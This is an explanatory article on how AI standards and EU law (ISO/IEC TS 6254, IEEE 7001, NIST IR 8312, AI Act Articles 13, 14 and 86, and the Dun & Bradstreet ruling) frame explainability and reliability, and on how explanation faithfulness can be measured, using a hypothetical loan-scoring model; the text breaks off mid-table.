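# Explainability and reliability requirements in AI standards, and how compliance with them can be checked

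## Standards, requirements and the two properties

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are published technical documents that set out how organisations should build, test, document or manage AI systems. Many of them, and a growing number of laws, deal with explainability, which is whether people can understand why a system behaves as it does, and reliability, which is whether it does its job dependably. Both matter most where a system's output changes someone's life, such as when a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan. Requiring a system to be explainable or reliable achieves little unless someone can check whether it meets the requirement. Engineers have long experience of checking reliability, though their methods are harder to apply to AI, and researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure for explainability.

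### What a standard is and who writes it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard in their drafting rules as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). They write AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42. By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and had 48 more in progress, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal.

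In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, the committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, do this work. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had published 18 documents by the same date and was working on 35. IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes its own standards, including one on the transparency of autonomous systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance.

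European committees often adopt international standards in full, but these do not always fit European law. For instance, ISO/IEC 42001, which helps organisations manage their AI, has different goals and definitions from the quality management system that EU law requires, so the European Commission asked for a new standard.

Any obligation to follow a standard comes from a law or contract that refers to it. Most standards cost money, and outsiders can often read only a preview or a draft. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards, the European standards that support EU laws.

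### "Shall" and "should"

The verb in a standard's provision shows whether it is a requirement. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as "objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled". Anyone who claims conformance has to meet these criteria without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning that the drafters consider one course particularly suitable but allow others, so a company can ignore every "should" and still truthfully claim conformance. "May" gives permission and "can" states a possibility. Drafters use "must" only for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law or a law of nature.

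Whether a document can contain requirements also depends on its type. An ISO/IEC Technical Report cannot. A Technical Specification can, but ISO and IEC publish one when they lack the consensus for a full International Standard or when the subject is still developing. The main international document on explainability, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), is a Technical Specification (TS 6254). The finished text has to be bought, but the opening pages of its March 2025 draft are free. The ISO/IEC definitions of explainability, transparency and explanation below come from that draft.

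The drafting rules also allow only requirements that someone can verify, and they ban subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength". The rules are stricter for reliability. A standard may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace that test. Explainability has no such special rule, but the general rule would still exclude a requirement such as "The system shall be sufficiently explainable".

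### From a property to a verdict

A requirement that can be checked includes a property, a measure that turns the property into a quantity, and an acceptance criterion. The criterion sets the threshold the quantity has to meet and, where the measurement is uncertain, how confident the tester has to be. An assessor then applies the criterion and gives a verdict.

Bicycle helmets illustrate how a property, a measure and a test procedure fit together. The property is the helmet's ability to soften a blow to the head. The measure is peak acceleration. Testers strap the helmet to a dummy head with an instrument inside, drop it onto an anvil and record the highest reading in g, the acceleration due to gravity. *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*, issued by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes a procedure that leaves little to the testers' judgement. They need at least eight helmets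 of each size. For at least four hours, they keep two at room temperature, two at about −15 °C, two at about 50 °C and two under water. They then drop four of the helmets four times each, on flat and hemispherical anvils, and the other four once each, on a kerb-shaped anvil. Helmets hit the flat anvil at 6.2 metres per second, after a drop of about two metres.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets the acceptance criterion for bicycle helmets: "The peak acceleration of any impact shall not exceed 300 g". One failing sample is enough to fail a helmet model. The regulator looks for the worst permissible combination of impact site, anvil, order of blows and conditioning, so a model with good average results can still fail. The maker or importer first certifies the helmet on the basis of a reasonable testing programme. It must keep the test records for at least three years and produce them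 within 48 hours if the regulator asks. The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* derived its requirements from voluntary standards already in use, which shows how a voluntary standard becomes binding.

Helmets are easy to set a standard for because everyone agrees on what the test result means, the test conditions are few, and one threshold suits a product with one purpose. AI systems have thousands of purposes. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define test methods and forms of evidence, and that separate documents set the thresholds for medicine, banking or transport. This would help with reliability,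 where measures exist and the dispute is mostly over what result is good enough. Explainability still lacks an agreed measure to which a threshold could apply.

### A lender's model

A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide on personal loans. The model's inputs are the applicant's monthly income, existing debts, years in the current job and missed payments over the past three years, and the size and length of the loan. It returns one number, the estimated probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The lender's software refuses any application that scores above 10 per cent and grants the rest, but a loan officer can overrule it. One applicant earns €2,400 a month, owes €9,000, has missed two payments and asks for €12,000 over four years. The model returns 14 per cent, so the software refuses the loan.

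The model consists of several hundred decision trees, each a small flow chart of yes-or-no questions, whose results add up to the score. A training program built the trees from the lender's past loans. Anyone at the lender can open the file and read every tree, but nobody can keep several hundred in mind at once. TS 6254 calls such a model an opaque box, meaning that its structure does not show its decision process in a form people can understand. Any explanation of the refusal therefore has to be post-hoc, which means that a separate program produces it by analysing the finished model.

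At least four people may want an explanation of a loan decision, for different reasons. The applicant wants to know what counted against her, whether the lender had her data right and what she could change. The loan officer has to decide whether to trust the score in this case or overrule it. An auditor looks mainly for patterns across applicants, such as whether the model relies on something that stands in for ethnicity. The developer is looking for faults, such as a field that the software reads in the wrong currency. The applicant and the officer need a local explanation, which deals with a single output. The auditor needs a global one, which describes how the model arrives at its outputs in general, and the developer will probably use both. A list of the twenty most influential tree splits might help the developer but would be useless to the applicant.

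### Five properties that come apart

ISO/IEC define explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. Whether a system is explainable therefore always depends on the audience.

The same draft defines an explanation as expressing either a rationale or a justification in a way that people can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a justification gives grounds that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not they affected it. If the lender tells the applicant that two missed payments are enough for a refusal under its credit policy, that is a justification, and it can be sound even though the model lowered her score because of her debts. A requirement for "an explanation" that doesn't specify which kind would let the lender give either.

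Transparency is broader than explainability. It means that the people concerned receive appropriate information about a system, such as its data sources, performance, limitations or design choices. It is also weaker in one way, because this information need not include the reasons for any output.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy, for European standards, as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed to do. It warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, which is only one of several possible metrics. If 95 of every 100 borrowers repay, a model that approves everyone has a statistical accuracy of 95 per cent, but it is no use to a lender because it never identifies the borrowers who won't repay.

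Robustness is the ability to keep performing when the inputs or surroundings change, for example when a form has a blank field or a recession begins. Reliability, in its usual engineering sense, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

A system can have any of these properties without the others. In a version of the lender's model that has none of them, nobody can follow how it produces its scores, and the lender discloses nothing about it. The scores barely predict who repays, a blank field distorts them, and the program crashes most afternoons. The lender could repair these faults one at a time, leaving the rest unchanged.

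- Replace the trees with a two-line rule that predicts no better. Loan officers now understand every refusal, so the model is explainable to them.
- Publish a frank account of the data, the error rates and the crashes. The model is now transparent. Everyone knows how bad it is, and no applicant knows why she got her score.
- Retrain it on better data, so that on complete and tidy forms it separates good borrowers from bad. It is now accurate.
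- Retrain it on damaged forms instead, until blank fields no longer move the scores. It is now robust, in that its poor performance stays the same.
- Fix the crashes. If the lender's specification asks only for a score within two seconds on every complete form, the model may run for a year without failing once, and it is reliable.

The last repair looks like a trick, and it depends on the words "as required". If the specification had also required the scores to predict repayment to some stated degree, the model could not have been reliable without being accurate. What counts as reliable depends on the specification, so a buyer needs to see the specification to know what a claim of reliability means.

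### High-risk systems and the ten areas

The most detailed legal requirements for these properties are in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its strictest rules, short of outright bans, apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products that EU law already regulates, or safety components of such products. Others are used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including judging individuals' creditworthiness. The lender's model is therefore high-risk, and the rules for it apply from December 2027. A software company that develops and sells such a model is its provider and the lender that uses it is the deployer, while a lender that builds its own model is both.

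The Act states its requirements in broad terms and leaves the detail to standards. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which resembles the phrase "adequate strength" that ISO and IEC forbid their drafters to use. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a legal presumption of conformity. In June 2025 the Commission therefore renewed an earlier request to CEN and CENELEC, as C(2025) 3871, for standards in ten areas: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, record keeping through logs, transparency and information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

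Where applicable, these standards must include test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must also reflect the state of the art, which the European Commission takes to mean accepted good practice, not necessarily research at the experimental stage. This could keep many newer ways of measuring explanations out of the standards for some time.

CEN and CENELEC missed both the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). At the time of that update, one harmonised standard, on quality management, had been published, and the rest were still in development. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) also criticised the lack of openness in the drafting.

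Neither explainability nor reliability is among the ten areas in the request. Explainability enters through transparency, since a deployer needs information to make sense of a system's output, and through human oversight, since a loan officer who cannot interpret a score cannot properly overrule it. Reliability enters through accuracy and robustness. The request comes closest to reliability when it repeats the Article 15 requirement that high-risk systems perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Portail Qualité's July 2026 list shows separate JTC 21 drafts for transparency (prEN 18229-2) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3). An older Portail Qualité list gives the number 18229-2 to accuracy and robustness, so a provider looking for either property should search by title rather than number.

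## What explainability requirements ask for

Rules on explainability impose three kinds of duty. A disclosure duty requires someone to provide information, such as a manual that lists a model's inputs and error rates. A capability duty requires that a system, or the organisation that runs it, be able to explain an output on request. An understanding duty requires someone to make sure that a particular audience understands what it needs to.

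Each duty needs a different check. An assessor can check disclosure by comparing the manual with a list of required contents. To check a capability, the assessor might pick fifty refused loan applications and ask for an explanation of each. To check understanding, the assessor has to show those explanations to loan officers or applicants and find out whether they understand them. A lender that provides explanations promptly can meet a capability duty but still fail an understanding duty if nobody can follow them.

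### ISO/IEC TS 6254

ISO/IEC published the final version of TS 6254 in September 2025. The full text costs 204 Swiss francs, so this description is based on the free preview and the March 2025 draft. According to its scope, the document provides "guidance concerning the applicability of the described approaches and methods". It sets no pass mark and imposes none of the three duties.

TS 6254 has limited legal use in Europe. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity, so a lender could follow all of TS 6254 without gaining one.

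The ISO/IEC document is more useful for working out who needs which explanation. It has separate headings for ten groups of stakeholders: users, developers, product or service providers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, AI subjects and authorities. In the lender's case, the loan officer is a user and the applicant is an AI subject. According to the introduction, service providers may need explanations to show that they comply with the law.

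A taxonomy then sorts explanations under four headings:

- the need, including the audience's expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the information
- the form, which can be numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based or interactive
- the technical approach, such as post-hoc interpretation or building the system from interpretable parts
- the technical constraints, such as how generally a method applies and what it requires of the display

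The lender could use these headings to specify that an applicant with no training gets a short text about one decision, and that an auditor gets numerical tables about the whole model.

TS 6254 covers the system from inception to retirement and places evaluation mainly under verification and validation. There it distinguishes "evaluation of the explainability component" from "explainability's contribution to evaluation". For example, the lender's developer might discover from some explanations that the software reads debts in the wrong currency. This helps to evaluate the model, but nobody has yet checked whether the explanations themselves are good. Later headings cover continuous validation and re-evaluation, since an explanation program that worked at launch may stop working when the lender retrains its model.

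The draft also defines two measurable properties, but neither definition includes a threshold. Behavioural accuracy is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the decisions the system actually made. Simulatability is people's ability to work out the system's output in their heads from the information they receive.

An annex covers concerns and limitations, and its headings in the March 2025 draft included confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, security and privacy, and information overload. Several of these can cause harm even when the explanation is true. For example, a fluent, confidently worded explanation may persuade a loan officer to accept a score she should have overruled.

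### Rationale and justification

The draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 allows an explanation to be either a rationale or a justification, so anyone checking an explanation has to know whether it is meant to report the real causes of the decision.

Suppose that none of the trees uses the refused applicant's missed payments to calculate her score, and that halving her debts of €9,000 would lower it from 14 per cent to 8. A letter citing the missed payments could still be a valid justification, but she might then wait three years for them to drop off her record, apply again with the same debts and be refused again. A rationale would have cited her debts, so she would have known to pay some of them off before reapplying.

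A lender that is free to give either a justification or a rationale will probably choose the justification, because it is easier to defend. An auditor can check a justification against the credit policy without opening the model, whereas checking a rationale requires running tests on the model itself. A faithfulness test cannot show that a justification is wrong, because a justification does not describe what happened inside the model. A justification can also hide discrimination. For example, the model might mark applicants down for a short time in their current job, which in effect penalises young people, and a letter about missed payments would not reveal this.

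A manager who wants to know whether the lender's policy permitted a refusal still needs a justification, which gives the grounds for the refusal regardless of how the model reached it. But a justification does not achieve the first two objectives listed in the draft, "identifying the causes of an incorrect decision" and "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons".

### Levels in IEEE 7001 and principles from NIST

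IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, contains requirements that a system can fail. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) helped to write the draft and describe it in *IEEE P7001*. The draft sets out five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each group it grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable). Each level from 1 up is a requirement stated in words, and the assessor decides whether the system demonstrably meets it. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* also describes five levels for each group in the published standard, from minimally acceptable to stringent.

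The drafters set level 1 at what well-designed systems of the time already offered or could easily add, and some higher levels depended on unfinished research. At the lowest level, certifiers receive documents showing how the manufacturer tested the system, and higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests. Winfield and colleagues suggest that a care robot could answer its user's question "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, say what it would do if the user fell. The requirements therefore range from disclosing documents to building systems that can explain themselves. The assessor checks whether the system has the required property and does not have to test anyone's understanding, although the draft defines transparency as information in a form meaningful to the stakeholder.

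The draft's definition also requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the action or decision, so a justification unconnected with those causes would not qualify. The standard is less clear about the loan applicant. The draft covers loan recommendation systems, but the loan officer is the user, which arguably leaves the applicant among the general public. The levels for the public concern recognising that one is facing a machine and knowing what data it collects, so they would not require that she be given an explanation of her refusal.

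NIST took another approach in its Internal Report 8312. NIST (2021) proposed four principles for explainable AI, without levels or thresholds:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes.
- Meaningful: individual users can understand the explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanations correctly reflect how the system produced its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

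The explanation principle requires that a system be able to explain its outputs, and the meaningful principle requires that people understand those explanations. The explanation accuracy principle rules out justifications that do not match the system's process. The knowledge limits principle covers when a system should give an answer at all. For instance, a model trained only on salaried borrowers should probably pass a self-employed applicant to a loan officer without scoring her. These principles are proposals in a report, so organisations can choose whether to adopt them.

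### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act is binding, and its articles on explanation create duties between different parties. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider to make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in testing, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the human oversight measures.

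Two items in Article 13's list directly concern explainability, and both are qualified by "where applicable". They cover the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that enables deployers to interpret that output. Article 13 is mainly a disclosure duty, although its purpose is to ensure that deployers understand the system. It does not require providers to give the loan applicant any information.

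Article 14 comes closest to requiring that people understand the system. In the European Commission's text, the system must be provided to the deployer so that the people overseeing it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

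The word "enabled" means that a provider has probably still complied if one loan officer ignores her training and misreads a score, but it has not complied if no trained officer can read the scores correctly. A trial with typical officers would be the natural evidence, and according to the JRC brief, the European standards are expected to set criteria for testing oversight measures, with people taking part where necessary. The point about automation bias is harder to test, because an officer can know about the bias and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should address only awareness when it could regulate the risk of bias directly.

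Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit-scoring systems. The decision must have legal effects, or affect the person about as seriously, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer, in the words of the European Commission's text, "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. This capability duty includes a standard of clarity. A lender that refuses credit in such a decision must be able to explain the refusal on request, but it does not have to prove that the applicant understood. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

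### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

For many credit decisions, EU law already provides such a right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what this means.

Case C-203/22 began when a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit too weak. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this would reveal trade secrets. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal.

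A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what CK should receive. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could verify this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

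In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person whose credit was assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The words "actually applied" require the real reasons for the decision, so a lender that quotes its credit policy when the model used other factors would not meet this test. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough. The lender must provide an explanation even if the model is complex.

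The judges suggested that a national court could accept as sufficient an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the accompanying press release, repeats this suggestion and notes that the judgment binds other national courts facing the same issue.

A company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision had done.

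The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify that the explanation is true. The company must give a true explanation, but the ruling gives her no right to verify it. She can check that the company holds correct data about her, and she is entitled to an explanation of why its two results differed. Beyond that, she depends on a regulator or judge to test what the company tells her.

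The lender's applicant relies on either the GDPR or Article 86, depending on how the loan officer uses the software's output. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the firm receiving it draws strongly on it. The GDPR therefore probably applies if officers nearly always let the software's refusal stand, and Article 86 applies instead if an officer really weighs each file.

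### Does the Act require explainable models?

Lawyers and engineers can read the AI Act as requiring explainable AI or as requiring only information that people can use. The disagreement is largely about what it means to "interpret" an output. Suppose the provider tells the loan officer in its instructions that, of every 100 past borrowers with a score of 14 per cent, about 14 defaulted, and that the scores are less accurate for the self-employed. In one sense she can now interpret the score and use it appropriately, but she still doesn't know why this applicant received it.

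Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, take the broader view that such laws implicitly require methods from explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops ways of explaining models. A legal expert among them sorted the Act's provisions by who receives an explanation, what it covers and when it comes, and the team translated the results into technical properties. On their reading, Article 86 requires a short, stable explanation of a single decision, given afterwards, that includes all the relevant factors and no irrelevant ones. Under Article 11, providers must document the whole model in detail before anyone uses it. Articles 13 and 14 require explanations of both individual outputs and the whole model, but these don't have to be short.

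These properties are interpretations, since the articles do not mention faithfulness or stability. Sovrano and colleagues used them to score explanation methods against the Act. They considered only methods that explain an opaque model from outside, so even under their broad reading, a provider can sell an opaque model with an explanation program attached.

aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to the same parts of Article 13. It presents them as practices that help a provider to comply, which is a weaker claim than that the law requires them.

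The Act's wording supports the narrower reading. It does not name any type of model or explanation method. Article 13 mentions explanatory capabilities "where applicable", and Article 14 mentions "available" interpretation tools only as an example. A provider whose system has no explanation function could argue that it has nothing to disclose. One objection is that this would give providers a reason to leave the function out. Also, Article 13's general duty to let deployers interpret outputs is not qualified by "where applicable" or "available".

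Article 86 strengthens the case for the broader reading in credit decisions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers challenge a decision effectively. An applicant who learns only that her score was 14 per cent and the limit was 10 has little to challenge. The Court's reasoning in C-203/22 supports the same conclusion, although that case concerned the GDPR.

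On balance, the Act does not require an interpretable model, and its wording does not require an explanation method in every high-risk system. A credit model is a harder case because the lender must explain individual decisions, which it cannot do for a model made of several hundred decision trees without some method of analysis. A provider that sells such a model without that method is taking a legal risk, and so is the lender that buys it.

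### The European drafts and an example from aviation

Harmonised standards could settle some of this. According to its public summary on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, prEN 18229-2 contains "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency", whereas TS 6254 contains no requirements. prEN 18229-2 is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service. It is unclear from the summary whether a system has to explain individual outputs.

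Less is public about prEN 18229-3, which covers human oversight. The German standards institute's page for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), shows that public comments closed in October 2026 and that copies cost at least €105.20.

In the JRC brief, the Commission's researchers suggested that the transparency standard could build on ISO/IEC 12792, the international taxonomy of transparency information, provided that it also covers risks to individuals and society. The European text would add requirements on the scope and structure of the documents that providers produce. For oversight, the researchers thought it might be impossible to prescribe measures for every system, so the standard should state how providers choose, implement and test them. These measures could range from technical aids for understanding a decision to staff training. If the final texts follow this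 approach, providers will have to choose an explanation method themselves and justify their choice.

Guidance for a single sector can be more specific, as in aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets separate explainability objectives for people who develop, certify or investigate a system and for those who operate it. For the first group, a company has to identify who needs explanations and what they need, and record enough data to explain the system's behaviour after a flight. Pilots and air traffic controllers need clear and unambiguous explanations at a suitable level of detail, in time to act on them. EASA also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, much like NIST's knowledge limits. The objectives cover both what the system can do and what people understand about it,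 but they set no general numerical pass mark.

### Writing a requirement that someone can check

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) offers drafters a template. Its definition of an explainable system includes the means of producing an explanation, what the explanation is about, whom it is for, its context and its goal. The system that explains can be separate from the one it explains, which fits the lender's post-hoc program. The paper's list of requirements separates the ability to produce an explanation from whether people understand it and whether it is correct.

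Using this template, the lender might write: "When the model refuses an application, the explanation program shall show the loan officer, within five seconds, every input that could on its own bring the score to 10 per cent or below, and the value it would need, so that the officer can decide whether to overrule." An assessor can check this by timing the program, and by changing the inputs and rerunning the model. The requirement covers capability and correctness, but to cover understanding, the lender would also have to specify how much better officers should decide with the explanation than without it.

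Leue and colleagues propose that only "provably correct" information that measurably improves understanding should count as an explanation. They support this with a review of earlier definitions and two invented traffic scenarios, so the proposal still needs testing on real systems. It would also exclude some popular methods, such as explaining a model with several hundred decision trees through a simplified version, which will usually be wrong somewhere. By contrast, anyone can rerun the model to confirm that lower debts would have changed a decision.

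### What the lender would have to do

Suppose the lender bought its model from a software company, which makes that company the provider and the lender the deployer.

| Text | Duty | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| TS 6254 | None | The lender may use it to list audiences and choose methods. |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Disclosure and capability, by level | If a contract names the standard, it should also set a level for each stakeholder group. |
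| IR 8312 | None binding; proposes capability and understanding | The lender may adopt the principles, which would mean accurate explanations and no scores for unfamiliar kinds of applicant. |
| Article 13 | Disclosure | The software company supplies instructions that let officers interpret and use the scores. |
| Article 14 | Understanding | The company equips officers to interpret a score correctly and overrule it. |
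| Article 86 | Capability | On request, the lender explains the software's role and the main elements of a refusal. |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Capability | The lender explains how the model actually used the applicant's data, in terms she can follow. |

A short letter to the refused applicant could list the data the model used and give her estimated risk of default, 14 per cent, and the limit of 10 per cent. It would add that the estimate would have been 8 per cent if her debts had been €4,500 instead of €9,000, and say whether a loan officer reviewed the result. A national court could well accept this explanation under the GDPR, and it would probably satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act too. The loan officer would need more information to judge whether to overrule the refusal, including how accurate the scores are for similar applicants.

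## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

The Dun & Bradstreet judgment entitles people to the reasons "actually applied" to them. Similarly, a US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice of its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites the official commentary on this rule, which requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Both legal systems therefore require faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the model's output.

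An explanation of an opaque model, such as the lender's several hundred trees, cannot be checked against a correct explanation, because nobody has one. If the lender had one, it would send that to the applicant and would not need an explanation program. Every test of faithfulness therefore measures a substitute for correctness, such as how far the score moves when the tester removes the inputs that the explanation lists as important.

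Most of these tests deal with feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in an output. Two programs that produce them, LIME and SHAP, come up repeatedly. LIME makes many altered copies of an application, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. SHAP estimates Shapley values, an idea from game theory. In their general forms, both need only the model's outputs, not its inner workings.

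### The arrears-or-debt rule

Suppose the lender replaces its trees with a single rule that refuses anyone who has arrears or high debt. The rule outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for a grant. An applicant has both arrears and high debt, so the rule refuses her. Anyone can read this model in full, but there are at least three defensible accounts of what each input contributed.

One approach is to remove a single input and measure how much the output changes. Her arrears and her debt are each enough for a refusal, so the output stays at 1 when only one of them is removed. Single deletion therefore scores both inputs at 0, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal.

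Shapley values give a different answer. Let N be the set of n inputs. Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in a set S have the applicant's values and all the others have those of a reference applicant, known as the baseline. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, change the inputs from the baseline's values to the applicant's one at a time, note how much the output moves when it is i's turn, and average this over all possible orders.

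The two inputs can be added in either order to a baseline applicant who has neither arrears nor high debt. If arrears are added first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and adding high debt changes nothing. If high debt is added first, it accounts for the whole increase. Each input's contribution averages 0.5 across the two orders, and the two averages add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the applicant and the baseline.

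A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change for the outcome to be different. Here, both inputs would have to change.

Each answer is right by its own definition, but how useful it is depends on the reader. An applicant who reads "debt: 0.5" may pay off her debt and expect to be halfway to a loan, when she would still be refused. An auditor who reads "arrears: 0" may wrongly conclude that the rule ignores arrears.

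Shapley values also depend on the baseline, so nobody can check them without knowing which baseline was used. If the reference applicant has high debt and no arrears, the rule refuses that person as well. There is then no difference between the two decisions to divide up, and both Shapley values are 0.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons in refusal notices. Shanklin and colleagues show that, when inputs act together, this method can leave out the ones whose correction would change the score most. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit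 history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed input. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a favourable baseline, the 75th percentile of each input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the approval threshold, because the notice is meant to show the applicant where she fell short. The US commentary supports this with an example method that compares her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

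### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test starts with the model, one application and an explanation that ranks the inputs. The tester replaces the top-ranked input with a neutral value, reruns the model and records the score. The tester then replaces the second input as well, and so on down the ranking. The scores form a curve, and a steep early drop counts in the explanation's favour. An insertion test starts with neutral values for all inputs and restores the applicant's own values in ranked order, so an early rise is a good result. Testers usually summarise each curve by its average height or the area under it.

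Two related measures each take only one step. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, and let R be the set of inputs the explanation names.

- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). Higher is better.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). Lower is better.

An explanation of the arrears-or-debt refusal might name only arrears. Removing the arrears leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible result under this rule. Keeping only the arrears also leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible result.

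These tests are weakest where the tester has to choose the neutral value. Setting income to zero on an application for €12,000 creates a form unlike any in the model's training data, and the score may change because the form is unusual. Substituting the average income or another applicant's income makes the form more realistic, but each choice can produce a different curve.

The names of the measures can also mislead. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines "sufficiency" as the extent to which two cases with the same explanation can be expected to have the same outcome. By this definition, a higher value is better. A standard that required "high sufficiency" without giving the formula could therefore reward opposite results, depending on which formula was used.

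### Infidelity and correlation

Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict how the score will change. The tester needs the model, the application, the attributions and a rule for generating disturbances. For each disturbance I, the tester subtracts I from the inputs, reruns the model and compares the actual change in score with the predicted one:

Infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

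The prediction, φ·I, is the sum of the attributions, each multiplied by the change in its input. Lower infidelity is better, and 0 means every prediction was exact.

The result depends heavily on which disturbances the tester uses. The table below gives the infidelity of three attributions for the arrears-or-debt refusal, with presence coded as 1 and absence as 0. In the middle column, the tester removes arrears alone, debt alone or both, each a third of the time.

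| Attribution to arrears and to debt | One input removed at a time | Arrears, debt or both removed | Both always removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| ⅓ and ⅓ | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
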